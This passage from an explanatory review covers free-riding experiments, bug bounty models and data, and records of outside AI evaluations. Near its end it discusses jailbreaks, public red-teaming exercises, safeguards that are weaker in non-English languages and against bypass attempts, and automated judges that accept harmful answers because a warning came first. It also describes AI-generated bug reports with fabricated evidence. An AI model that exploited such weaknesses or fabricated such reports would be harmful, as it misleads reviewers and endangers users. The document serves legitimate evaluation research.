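| Joint | Visible | 10% | 71% | 77% | 27% |
| Separate | Hidden | 47% | 50% | 61% | 39% |
| Separate | Visible | 50% | 57% | 61% | 39% |

Making effort visible on a joint project raised first-stage effort rather than lowering it, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.058). The students seemed to understand the problem, since they became more pessimistic when a partner's hard work failed, expected their partners to react in the same way, and put in less effort when pessimistic. But they still worked hard in the first stage. Brütt suggests that they wanted to set an example and establish a norm of high effort.

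The title's claim that teams "overcome" free riding is too strong in one respect. A good joint project's chance of succeeding in a given stage is the average of the partners' efforts. In the visible case, the predicted efforts would give a good project a 79% chance of succeeding by the end of the second stage, and a rough calculation from the observed averages gives the same figure. The students mostly did the work earlier than predicted, without raising the overall chance of success. Working earlier could still matter a lot for evaluators, since a flaw found before release does less harm than one found afterwards.

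In the earlier models, announcing a new testing partner could lead other evaluators to test less. Brütt's experiment gives some reason to expect them to test more if they see themselves as a team and can observe how hard the others are working, which an announcement alone doesn't show.

### Who tests when one search is enough

Free riding is harder to manage when only one person needs to act. *Let George Do It* describes the *volunteer's dilemma*, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985. In this best-shot problem, each member of a group makes a yes-or-no choice about taking a costly action, and everyone benefits if at least one person takes it.

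If identical players can't agree on who will volunteer, each may decide at random. Suppose each player gains 1 if anyone volunteers, but loses 0.2 by volunteering. A player is indifferent between volunteering and not when there is a 20% chance that nobody else will. At least one person then volunteers 96% of the time in a group of two, but only 87% of the time in a group of five. However, in a laboratory version played once in groups of 3 to about 100 people, the share who volunteered didn't fall steadily as the groups grew.

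In a laboratory study, *Heterogeneity, coordination and the provision of best-shot public goods*, Cherry, Cotten and Kroll (2013) point out that identical players have no obvious way to settle who should contribute, so several may provide the same thing, or nobody may. Most real groups are unequal, and everyone may expect the most capable member to act. Differences between evaluators could help them coordinate in the same way, if each knows roughly what the others can do.

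### When free information increases buying

A government or developer that promises to publish test results might expect others to gather less information of their own. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues tested this in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* with 156 undergraduates in Guatemala and the United States. Each had to guess whether a jar was red or blue. A red jar held 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, and a blue jar the reverse. Participants got four free draws from the jar and could buy up to five more, at a price that varied by round. They saw four, two or none of the free draws before deciding how many to buy.

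The effect of promised draws depended on what people already believed. Someone who has seen three red balls and one blue gives red a 69% chance. If no more free draws are coming, buying one or two balls is pointless, because even two blue ones would only produce a tie. Someone who has seen two red balls and no blue ones also gives red a 69% chance. But if this person expects two more free draws, buying a single ball could matter, because all three new balls might be blue.

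People in the second position bought at least one ball 54% of the time, compared with 35% in the first. When the same people faced both positions, the gap was smaller (41% versus 31%). Promised free draws had the opposite effect, and reduced buying, only when the draws so far were evenly split and people had no leaning either way.

This fits Shah and colleagues' result that one source can make another less valuable only if the first could change the decision by itself. Two more free draws can't overturn a lead of two, but they can easily settle a tie.

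The extra information people bought didn't help them guess correctly. But an evaluator's extra testing might be useful even if it doesn't change the release decision, because the developer can fix any flaw the evaluator finds.

### Whether people recognise complements

People can respond to complements only if they notice them. Artemov and Pan (2026) studied this with 180 participants in Melbourne in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*. In their task, three students choose between two schools in a random order of priority. School A has one place, worth AU$30. School B has room for everyone and is worth either AU$40 or AU$10 to each student, with equal probability. Before choosing, a student can pay to learn what School B is worth to them.

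One student's research makes the next student's research more valuable. A student who doesn't investigate will prefer School A. If the first student doesn't investigate, they take the place at A and the second student has no choice, so investigating is worth nothing to the second student. If the first student investigates, there is a 50% chance that they will prefer School B and leave the place at A free. The second student then has a choice half the time, and investigating is worth AU$2.50 to them.

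Artemov and Pan told participants whether two computer-controlled students had investigated, then asked how much they would pay to investigate themselves. In theory, everyone except a student who knew they were first should have offered more when the students who might choose before them had investigated. Few did so consistently:

| What participants knew about their priority | Offered more | Offered less | No consistent response |
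|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 22% | 59% |
| Whether they were in the top two | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| Their exact place | 40% | 12% | 48% |

Participants who knew nothing about their priority mainly struggled to work out how the other students' research affected their own chances. Those who knew more made fewer of these mistakes, but many still offered too much or too little even when the experimenters told them their chances. When the other players were human, participants were right only 40% to 44% of the time in predicting how many of the other two would investigate (none, one or both).

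The theory predicted that partial knowledge of priority would produce the highest total payoffs at the costs in the main experiment, but full knowledge produced higher ones. If this applies to AI evaluation, a developer that wants one group to build on another's work should probably tell both groups how their tests fit together. But people may find it easier to see that two test results are useful together than to see the complementarity in this experiment, which comes from a place becoming free.

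### Buying too much or too little

In the jar experiment, people bought information more often than the theory predicted, and bought more of it. Aycinena and colleagues found that risk aversion couldn't explain this. They list experiments on auctions, asset markets and school choice that had the same result. Proposed explanations include curiosity and a wish to avoid regret. In the Melbourne experiment, about 17% of participants would pay for information that couldn't affect their choice.

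Yet participants in Melbourne offered less on average than the theory predicted. They had investigated too much early in their 15 practice rounds, but did so less as they gained experience. Professional evaluators have far more practice than a student in a first session, so they may be less likely to investigate too much.

Artemov and Pan cite two experiments in which people bought too much information when it was expensive and too little when it was cheap. If evaluators behave this way, cheaper access will increase their testing by less than the models predict. Still, in the jar experiment, 70 of the 84 American students bought significantly less information when the price was higher.

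People can also respond too weakly to what they have learned. In the Sydney experiment, people who couldn't learn from each other should have tried the risky option all the time until its chance of being good fell to 23%, then stopped. They tried it 78% of the time just before that point and, in the games that lasted long enough, between 66% and 76% of the time after it.

### What people expect evidence to do to others

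The persuasion models predict that advocates investigate less when they expect a rival's evidence to correct some of the reader's suspicion. Agranov and Detkova (2026) tested this expectation in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*.

In the experiment, participants who started with the same belief as someone else didn't expect new evidence to shift that person's belief in either direction on average. Participants who started with a different belief expected the evidence to move the other person towards their own view. Both findings agree with the theory, but participants' expectations changed less than it predicts when the quality of the evidence changed. In an earlier version of the work, Detkova attributed this partly to people's reluctance to change their own beliefs and partly to their recognition that others are reluctant too.

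In the persuasion models, an advocate cuts back more when the rival is more reliable. An advocate who pays little attention to the rival's reliability will cut back by a similar amount whoever the rival is. The difference between how much work a very good evaluator crowds out and how much a mediocre one does may therefore be smaller than the models predict.

### How far the results apply to evaluators

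The participants were mostly students playing for small sums. Average earnings were about AU$24 in Sydney, €33 in Amsterdam and AU$33 in Melbourne, and sessions lasted from 50 minutes to about two and a half hours. An evaluator may commit several people for months and can take advice before deciding, so it may make fewer mistakes in calculating what a test is worth.

The experimenters also told participants the odds, such as 60 balls in 100 or a 50% chance of a good project, but nobody can tell an evaluator how many flaws a new model has. Hoelzemann and Klein describe earlier experiments by Anderson in which people explored uncertain options too little, partly because they disliked not knowing the odds. Evaluators might therefore avoid unfamiliar kinds of test that are worth trying.

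The students in these tasks had no organisation's reputation or mission at stake, whereas an evaluator that wants credit for its own findings has an extra reason to keep testing. Evaluators also deal with the same few groups on one model after another, so they can agree to divide the work and notice if a group does less than its share. Brütt's students changed partners every round, and Hoelzemann and Klein's played only a few short games together.

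In the four experiments on acquiring information, participants did not have to decide what to disclose. They either saw each other's results automatically or learned something that mattered only to themselves. The experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether penalties for hiding bad results discourage investigation, or whether a second advocate leads the first to reveal less.

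## Bug bounties: models and records of paid independent search

Software companies run something close to a real market for independent testing through *bug bounties*, which are rewards they pay to outsiders who report flaws in their products. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, trace the practice to a programme Netscape started in 1995. A company announces what people may test and how much it will pay. *Hunters* then look for flaws and report them privately. Reviewers check each report before the company pays, in a process called *triage*. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run both public and invitation-only programmes for many companies.

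### Why hunters race each other

A company usually pays only for the first valid report of a flaw, because later reports add little new information. If it also paid for duplicates, two friends could share one discovery and both collect. In the free-riding models, an evaluator benefits when someone else finds a flaw, but a bounty hunter loses the prize when someone else reports it first.

A race can discourage search too. Suppose two hunters look for the same flaw, with the same quadratic search costs as in the earlier model. The bounty is worth 1, and if both find the flaw, each is equally likely to be first. Hunter A's expected reward is q_A(1 − q_B/2), so A searches until

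q_A = (1 − q_B/2)/k

The same rule applied to an evaluator that valued others' discoveries half as much as its own, so coverage is again 64% when k = 2.

If the company also paid for duplicates, coverage would rise to 75%, and its average payment would rise from 0.64 to 1. But it could get the same coverage for the same average payment by instead raising the first-report bounty to 1.33. Refusing to pay for duplicates therefore needn't reduce search if the bounty is large enough to offset the risk of coming second. Hunters who dislike uncertainty would need a slightly larger bounty.

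### How rivals discourage some hunters and spur others

Attackers look for flaws too. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model a race between hunters and attackers, in which only the first to find a severe flaw gains anything. The company first chooses its release date and its bounties. Each expert hunter then chooses how intensely to search:

effort = K(p + r) / (c(n + m))

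Here K is the probability that a severe flaw remains at release, p is the bounty, r is the value of the reputation gained, and c measures the cost of searching. There are n expert hunters and m attackers. A later release gives the company more time to do its own testing, which lowers K and so gives hunters less reason to search. Halving the cost of searching doubles each hunter's effort.

Each hunter puts in less effort when there are more competitors. With ten attackers and a fixed bounty, going from five hunters to ten cuts each hunter's effort by a quarter, although total effort still rises by half. Gal-Or and colleagues find that a company running a private programme should invite fewer experts than the attackers it expects. For example, it should invite about five if it expects ten attackers. This maximises the company's profit after it pays bounties, so inviting a different number might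 find more flaws.

In that formula, only the number of rivals matters. Gal-Or and colleagues also describe a version in which it matters how hard they work. If a hunter's effort is a and all rivals together make an effort of R, the hunter is first with probability

a/(a + R)

A little more effort raises this probability by R/(a + R)² per unit. As R grows, that gain rises while R is smaller than a, then falls once R is larger. For example, suppose a prize is worth 100 and effort a costs a²/2:

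| Rivals' total effort | Hunter's best effort | Hunter's chance of being first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 27 | 3 | 10% |

A hunter with little competition works harder when rivals do more, because the lead is no longer safe (effort is then a strategic complement). A hunter who is already behind works less when rivals do more (a strategic substitute). When three or more equal hunters compete, each is behind the others combined, so each works less when the others do more. If this carries over to AI evaluation, a new rival might lead a specialist who is almost alone in a subject to test more, but would lead groups that all test the same popular chatbot to test less.

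In this version, someone always finds the flaw eventually, so total effort determines how soon. Each side's share of that effort determines whether a hunter or an attacker finds it first.

### Planting a flaw to attract hunters

Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, study whether people search at all. Each hunter has a private cost of searching. Those who search have a fixed chance of finding each flaw, and the company awards the prize to one of the finders at random. A hunter searches only if their cost is below a threshold, which is lower when there are more rivals because each hunter is then less likely to win.

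A company with a small budget may attract too few hunters. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that it also plant an artificial bug and offer a prize for finding it. Hunters can be sure the planted bug exists, unlike a real flaw, and the company can make it easy to find, so a prize for it attracts more hunters than an equal prize for a real flaw. Those hunters may also find real flaws. One planted bug is enough, because putting all the money on the easiest one attracts the most hunters.

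The paper's numerical example has two hunters, each with a search cost equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A real flaw exists with a probability of 50%, and each hunter who searches has a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. Finding it is worth 2 to the company, which can promise only 0.5 in prizes. If the company offers the full 0.5 for the real flaw, hunters search when their cost is below 0.12, and the chance that someone finds the flaw, if it exists, is 12%. If the company instead moves 0.21 of the money to a planted bug that every searcher finds, hunters search when their cost is below 0.22, and the chance of finding the real flaw rises to 21%. The company's expected gain after paying the prizes rises from 0.088 to 0.111. With a budget above about 0.94, the company wouldn't need the planted bug.

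Planting a bug works because anyone who makes the effort to search for it also looks for the real flaw. In practice, though, a hunter might collect the easy prize and stop. The company could reduce that risk by making the planted bug look like any other flaw, but it would then have to prove afterwards that the bug was planted. Gersbach and colleagues suggest publishing a coded description of the bug in advance and revealing its contents at the end.

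The company can also count how many hunters find a planted bug, which gives some idea of how thoroughly they are searching. Capture-recapture studies use marked fish in a similar way. Reviewers can then give priority to reports from hunters who found the bug.

### What happens when searching gets cheaper

Gersbach and colleagues also analyse a public programme with a very large crowd, where only the people with the lowest costs take part. Hunters keep joining until the expected prize just covers the cost of searching. The table applies their formula to a prize of 5 for one flaw, with the same 50% chances as before and no planted bug. The last three columns assume that the flaw exists.

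| Lowest cost of searching | Average number of hunters | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Average number of reports | Share of reports that are duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 37% | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 89% | 2.2 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 9.9 | 99% | 5.0 | 80% |

Halving the cost from 1 to 0.5 more than doubles coverage. Halving it again raises coverage by only ten percentage points but more than doubles the number of reports. The company pays a single prize however many people find the flaw, but its reviewers have to read every report. Coverage also rose in the free-riding model when two equal evaluators got the same discount.

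### What HackerOne's records show

The software developer Eric Raymond claimed that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people look, every flaw will be easy for someone. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues examined this claim in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2018), using the amounts and dates of rewards in 35 public programmes on HackerOne up to early 2016.

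Maillart and colleagues found that the number of rewarded discoveries in a programme grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many discoveries. Each researcher found only a limited number of flaws in any one programme, which they take as support for the theory that each person has a different combination of skills and notices different things.

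This is weaker evidence for Raymond's claim than it looks, because it doesn't show what another hunter would add to the same programme. A large product with many flaws will attract more hunters and produce more discoveries, even if the hunters' searches overlap heavily. The data also come from rewards, so they probably leave out people who searched and earned nothing. If everyone in the data has at least one discovery, the number of discoveries will rise with the number of people.

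Maillart and colleagues conclude that hunters are "complements", by which they mean that one hunter can't replace another. They don't mean that hunters' efforts are strategic complements, where more effort by one hunter encourages more effort by others. Hunters with different skills could find different flaws and still lose interest when many others join.

The rate of discovery usually peaked within weeks of a programme's launch. It then declined in proportion to the programme's age raised to the power of −0.4, or by about a quarter each time the age doubled. For an individual hunter, the chance of making many discoveries in one programme fell faster than the total reward rose, so the expected payoff declined. The expected payoff across all programmes kept rising slowly, so hunters did better by switching programmes than by continuing to search the same one.

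Maillart and colleagues tested whether new programmes drew hunters away from existing ones. They compared 1,212 monthly report counts, allowing for each programme's age, its average bounty and the popularity of the company's website. Each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Contrary to their expectation, older programmes lost fewer reports than newer ones. When they also allowed for lasting differences between programmes, the loss was 1.2 reports for a brand-new programme and fell to zero at about 16 months, although this effect of age was only marginally significant. Perhaps older programmes had few hunters left who were willing to switch.

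The records don't show whether the missing reports would have contained new flaws or mostly duplicates, but they suggest a crowding-out effect that the single-product models omit. When a developer makes access to its newest model cheaper, evaluators may test that model more and others less, including older models that many people may still use.

### What hunters think about duplicates and disputes

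Akgul and colleagues asked 56 bug bounty hunters to list what affected their participation, then had 159 rate the importance of the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. Slow or missing responses were the biggest of 16 challenges, followed by dissatisfaction with how companies judged reports. Duplicate reports were among the top five.

Some interviewees thought duplicates were inevitable. Three said duplicates were mainly a problem for people who went after easy flaws, and two said they avoided flaws they expected to be popular with other hunters. A race should encourage this, because the chance of being first falls when many people look in the same place. Twelve preferred newer programmes, mostly because they expected more flaws to remain, while six preferred older ones, partly because the staff had more experience handling reports.

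Hunters usually can't check whether a report marked as a duplicate really is one. Some of the 24 people interviewed suspected companies of calling reports duplicates to avoid paying, and four said it was reassuring when the company added them to the original report, even without a reward. Sixteen recalled disagreeing with a company's decision about a report, usually over whether the flaw was real, how severe it was, whether it was a duplicate, or whether they could publish it. Platforms can mediate these disputes, but eight interviewees described the mediation negatively and five positively. Four thought the platforms favoured the companies that pay them.

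These disputes can reduce disclosure as well as search. Two hunters said they might not report a possible flaw, to avoid arguing about whether it was in the programme's scope. The expected argument is a disclosure cost, as the term was used earlier, and it lowers public coverage even though the hunter has already done the work.

Sixteen interviewees said that hunting without a safe harbour was legally risky, and six wouldn't consider a programme that lacked one. Hunters in the larger survey rated reputation as one of the least important benefits, well below money and learning. This is some evidence against models in which recognition is a good substitute for cash, though people may not like to admit that they care about status. Akgul and colleagues couldn't reach people who had wanted to take part but never managed to, so the survey may understate the barriers to entry.

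### How AI tools increased the number of reports

AI tools have recently reduced the work of looking for software flaws, and have probably reduced the work of writing a report even more, since anyone can ask a language model for a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a surge of such reports, some with fabricated evidence, that take reviewers hours to disprove. It also notes that bug hunters use AI to find real flaws faster.

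Invalid reports were already common. Gersbach and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found less than 25% of submissions to major platforms were valid. Only 1,400 of the 9,942 HackerOne reports that Zheng and colleagues collected were invalid, but their data include only public reports, and companies have little reason to publish the worst ones.

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) collects examples of what happened next. Bugcrowd said its queue grew by 334% in three weeks. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Months earlier, the lead maintainer had said that even lowering the reward would put off some highly skilled researchers.

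An increase in reports can reduce the number of flaws that a company learns about. Suppose reviewers can check 100 reports a month. At first they receive exactly 100, of which 25 describe real and distinct flaws. Then cheap AI tools raise the number of reports to 400, of which 40 describe real and distinct flaws. Hunters are now finding 60% more flaws, but if the reviewers pick 100 reports at random, they will confirm only ten flaws on average, down from 25.

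Reviewers could use AI to sort the reports, but this didn't work very well when Zheng and colleagues tried it. GPT-5 accepted 91% of the valid reports in their test but rejected only 28% of the invalid ones. If three quarters of incoming reports were invalid and GPT-5 performed as it did in the test, about 70% of the reports it accepted would still be invalid. A smaller model trained on past decisions rejected 43% of the invalid reports. Giving the language models a list of common reasons for rejection also helped. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so current ones may do better.

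Platforms and companies responded mainly by making it harder to submit reports. Oyama and colleagues list several kinds of rule:

- GitHub requires a working demonstration of each flaw.
- Immunefi limits new hunters to one report a day until they have earned a first payment.
- Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam or low-effort AI output.
- Node.js, a software project with a programme on HackerOne, blocks newcomers who have no record of valid reports.

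These rules affect honest hunters very differently. A deposit that the platform returns after any good-faith mistake costs a careful hunter little. If reviewers wrongly keep 5% of honest hunters' deposits and correctly keep 95% of spammers', a $20 deposit costs an honest hunter an average of $1 per report and a spammer $19. A ban on newcomers excludes honest and dishonest ones alike, and those excluded may include the people most likely to look in unusual places.

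Demanding proof can also backfire. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, but reviewers closed the reports without a reward because they wanted a demonstration that would have required an actual attack. When Zheng and colleagues compared nearly identical reports, they found that hunters with better reputations tended to get more favourable decisions, so reputation rules may reinforce an existing bias.

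### What higher entry costs do to the search

To study the effect of such rules, Oyama and colleagues add an entry cost to the race between hunters and attackers. Hunters join until their expected payoff only just covers this cost. Attackers never use the platform, so they don't pay it. In the main example, there are ten attackers and the bounty stays fixed when the entry cost rises by about 36%:

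| | Lower entry cost | Higher entry cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hunters | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Effort per hunter | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Total effort by hunters | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Each hunter's chance of being first to a severe flaw | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Chance that any hunter is first | 44% | 20% |

The remaining hunters face fewer rivals and each works about 17% harder, but this offsets only a small part of the loss. Total effort still falls by 60%, and attackers find many more flaws before the hunters do. A platform might not notice the problem, because the average hunter is now more successful.

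In the free-riding model, admitting a newcomer could lower coverage because one strong evaluator sharply cut back its testing. Here no single hunter finds more than a tiny share of the flaws, so losing many hunters affects coverage much more than the extra effort of those who stay.

The company may still benefit, because fewer reports cost less to check. In Oyama and colleagues' model, the higher entry cost hurts the company if triage costs less than about 0.211 per unit of hunters' effort and helps it if triage costs more. This threshold is in the model's own units, so a company can't compare it directly with its costs in dollars. The threshold also depends on what attackers gain from a flaw. When Oyama and colleagues lowered that gain so that attackers won only 5% to 50% of the races, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20.

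In the main example, the higher entry cost never helps a company that can also change its bounty. If the company wants fewer reports, it can lower the bounty, which also saves money.

The model's most serious omission is worthless reports. It therefore includes the harm from deterring good hunters but not the main benefit platforms hoped for. In the example with 400 reports, a rule that removed 300 worthless ones would let reviewers confirm all 40 real flaws. A rule could deter up to 30 of the 40 real reports and still leave the company no worse informed than during the flood, if it also deterred enough spam. Oyama and colleagues therefore prefer filters that remove bad reports without discouraging good hunters, but acknowledge that such filters are hard to build.

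They also assume that hunters and attackers look for the same flaws. The research organisation RAND found that the chance of two parties independently discovering the same flaw was below 1% over 90 days and about 40% over 14 years. If attackers mostly find different flaws, losing hunters helps attackers less in the short run, but a bounty also protects less against them.

### Why flaws in AI models are harder to buy

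A reviewer can often confirm a software flaw by following the bounty hunter's instructions once. Flaws in AI models are usually probabilistic, because the same input can produce different answers. Suppose a jailbreak works on 5% of attempts. A reviewer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no success and may reject a valid report. The reviewer would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A rule that requires a working demonstration would therefore favour reliable jailbreaks, although an attacker who can automate thousands of attempts may find an unreliable one good enough.

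Flaws in AI models are also hard to count, which matters more when payment depends on whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw. If the company defines a flaw narrowly, hunters can earn several bounties by rewording one discovery, but if it defines a flaw broadly, it may reject an important new variant as a duplicate and pay nothing. Software hunters already argue about duplicates, even though they can often point to a particular piece of faulty code.

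A bigger difference is that flaws in AI models can be harder to repair. In the race models, the first discovery ends the contest because the company then fixes the flaw. An AI developer can block a reported prompt or train the model to refuse it, but similar prompts may still work, and the extra training may change the model's behaviour elsewhere. If a flaw survives its first repair, a second hunter who finds another way to exploit it provides useful information, but a bounty that pays only the first finder gives that hunter no financial reason to look.

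An AI developer might therefore do better to pay for evidence about a whole class of failures, such as how often a method succeeds and on which topics, than for single examples. Later hunters could then be paid for showing that a fix hadn't worked. But the developer would have to judge how much each report added, which is slower than checking who reported first and leaves more room for dispute.

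## What outside testing of AI models has covered

Records of AI testing mostly show which models people tested, on which subjects, and how the models scored, whereas bug bounty records count reported flaws. Recent collections are large enough to show where evaluators' effort goes, but they don't list the flaws that evaluators found, so they give only indirect evidence about coverage.

### What developers and outsiders report

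*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published when they released a model with 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. It covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. It scored each report on each subject from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test and its result).

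Developers averaged 0.77 out of 3 and outsiders 2.64, and outsiders scored higher on all seven subjects. Part of this gap probably comes from how Reuel and colleagues found their sources. They searched for outside work subject by subject, so they included a paper on bias because it covered bias. They included a developer's report because the company had released a model, and scored it zero on every subject it left out. A developer that describes two subjects perfectly and skips the other five averages 0.86, while an outside paper that describes one subject perfectly averages 3 if nobody scores it on the rest.

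The comparison is therefore better evidence that developers leave a lot out than that outsiders test more thoroughly. Reuel and colleagues also scored how fully a report described a test, not how good the test was.

The average score for developers' reporting on the environment fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Someone at a for-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that the environment had become "a touchy subject". Only 8% of developers' release reports covered the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and outsiders hardly covered them either. Free access to a model wouldn't help much with these subjects, because asking the model questions won't reveal how much energy training used or what the labellers earned.

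Developers and outsiders both gave sensitive content the most consistent attention. Outsiders would presumably have spent less effort on it if they mainly filled the gaps that developers left. Developers' staff said that sensitive content was easier to measure than the other subjects and that companies worried about their reputations. These reasons could lead both groups to test it, even if each would test it more if the other did not.

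The collection leaves out evaluations that AISI, METR and Apollo carried out with developers, because those mostly concern other subjects, such as biological weapons. It therefore can't show how much outside effort goes to social harms and how much goes to the dangerous capabilities these groups study.

### Which models get the most attention

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger collection of test scores of every kind, drawn from leaderboards, research papers and test logs. By May 2026 it had about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

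Five companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba) made 23 of the 24 models with the most results. These 24 models average about 725 results each, and OpenAI's GPT-4o has 4,443. Together, the 24 account for less than 8% of all results. The rest are spread across thousands of lesser-known models, which average fewer than ten each.

These counts are rough. The collection lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet twice, once with hyphens and once without, and combining the two entries would move it from seventh place to second. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, so the totals depend heavily on what that site collects. The collection also includes developers' tests of their own models, so the counts don't measure outside testing alone.

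There are several possible reasons for the concentration:

- **Importance:** a flaw in a model with many users can do more harm, so testing popular models more may be the right choice.
- **Convenience:** researchers already know how to use the leading models, and readers expect to see them in comparisons.
- **Age:** GPT-4o and GPT-4 have had longer to accumulate results than newer models, so the most tested systems aren't necessarily the ones that most need testing now.
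- **Cost:** evaluators may prefer models that are cheap to run.

Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders tested American models most and Chinese models second. They attributed this mainly to popularity, though they note that reliable usage figures are scarce. Cost doesn't seem to be the main reason some models are tested more than others. Only six of the 24 most tested systems have *open weights*, meaning anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The other 18 are available only through their developers or a cloud company, usually for a fee.

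Even an accurate count of the tests run on a model wouldn't be enough to work out how many of its flaws they have covered, because that also depends on how much the tests overlap and how many flaws the model has. A specialist might spend a month attacking a model and find only flaws that were already known.

### What it would cost to repeat the tests

Batzner and colleagues estimated the cost of rerunning all 230,000 tests. They assumed that each benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model reads about 100 tokens (short pieces of text) and writes about 20 per question. The total would be about $4,000 with a very cheap model, about $221,000 with a more expensive model and a second model to grade the answers, and about $368,000 with one of the most expensive models.

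The highest figure is about half a percent of METR's $71 million in funding commitments, so the price of using a model to answer short questions isn't a serious obstacle for a well-funded evaluator. But Batzner and colleagues left out the cost of staff, failed attempts, repeated runs, human graders, long reasoning and tests of *agents* (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools). These items make up much of the work of testing for dangerous capabilities, and Batzner and colleagues expect them to raise the cost by orders of magnitude.

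Repeating a test doesn't always give the same result. For example, different evaluators reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same version of Meta's Llama model on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, because they used different testing software. Someone who saw only these two scores might think one evaluator had found a weakness the other had missed.

Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results question by question. On one benchmark, the original and new tests had selected different examples despite following the same instructions. On another, one model's original answers were blank and had received zeros, but the model produced answers when they reran it. These repeats found faults in the records rather than new flaws in the models, which is useful if people rely on the old scores. About 98% of the results in the collection don't identify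 the service that ran the model, so it can be hard to tell why two scores differ.

### Public red-teaming exercises

Public red-teaming exercises, which rely on volunteers, are closer to a search for flaws. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three such exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped run in late 2024.

The first exercise was part of a pilot programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They tested three language models in three settings: a meal planner that might give harmful advice, a travel adviser that might make factual errors, and a film guide that might reveal spoilers. The organisers then chose participants from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held at a security conference in October 2024. Two teams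 there tested office software from four companies that had applied to take part, looking for failures in six categories of risk. The third exercise, run in partnership with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for cultural and linguistic bias across nine Asia-Pacific countries.

Kennedy and colleagues, who include several of the organisers, argue that these exercises produce meaningful results and that many countries could run them. Their paper omits the numbers needed to check this, including the number of attempts, the number of distinct flaws, the overlap between participants, and how many of the 457 people who enrolled went on to test anything.

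With hundreds of participants, even a simple list of who found each flaw would let the organisers use capture-recapture to estimate how many flaws remain. They could also see whether the 400th participant still found anything new.

Selecting the highest scorers for a second round combines a broad search with a more intensive one, but it may increase overlap between testers' findings. Participants in the first round tried to produce as many failures as possible, so someone who exploited one easy weakness many times might outscore someone who found a single unusual flaw. If the aim is coverage, the organisers might do better to choose people who found flaws that nobody else did.

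### When several governments test the same models

Government institutes have tested the same models together, which gives more direct evidence about whether evaluators split or repeat the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes and found no published exercise after these. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024, and larger exercises followed in February and July 2025.

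Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report the multilingual tests from February. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report the July tests of AI agents, which had two parts. The institutes divided the work in three different ways:

| Test | Who ran the models | What the other institutes did |
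|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore ran every language; Japan and Australia each repeated one | Translated prompts and judged the answers in their own languages |
| Fraud and leaks of private information by agents | Singapore ran the main tests; France and South Korea ran variations | Translated tasks and judged the agents' behaviour; Kenya also wrote new tasks |
| Cybersecurity skills of agents | The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran a common baseline, then each changed different settings | Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results |

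Dividing the work by language lets each institute do testing that the others would find hard to do. Vij and colleagues found that the two models' safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, especially against attempts to bypass them. But the English answers did worse on privacy than those in some other languages. An evaluator that tested only one language would have missed some of these failures.

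The institutes also checked how often an automated judge agreed with human reviewers. The two disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In most of these disagreements, the model had given a warning but then provided harmful information, and the judge had accepted the answer because of the warning. Any institute that relied only on this judge would have missed those failures.

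Human reviewers in different countries can also have good reasons to disagree about whether the same answer shows a flaw, because their laws may differ. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright on T.S. Eliot's work expired in 2016, so some prompts meant to test whether a model would help violate copyright no longer described a violation.

The cybersecurity tests were partly a replication, since three institutes began with the same benchmarks and settings. They tried every task ten times, and the results often varied between attempts. On one benchmark of 79 tasks, one model had both successes and failures on 45 tasks, and the other had both on 39. If a model solves a task half the time, two institutes that each try it once will get different results half the time. With ten attempts, each institute has a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one success.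 Seah and colleagues found that going from five attempts to ten made the average success rate only slightly more certain.

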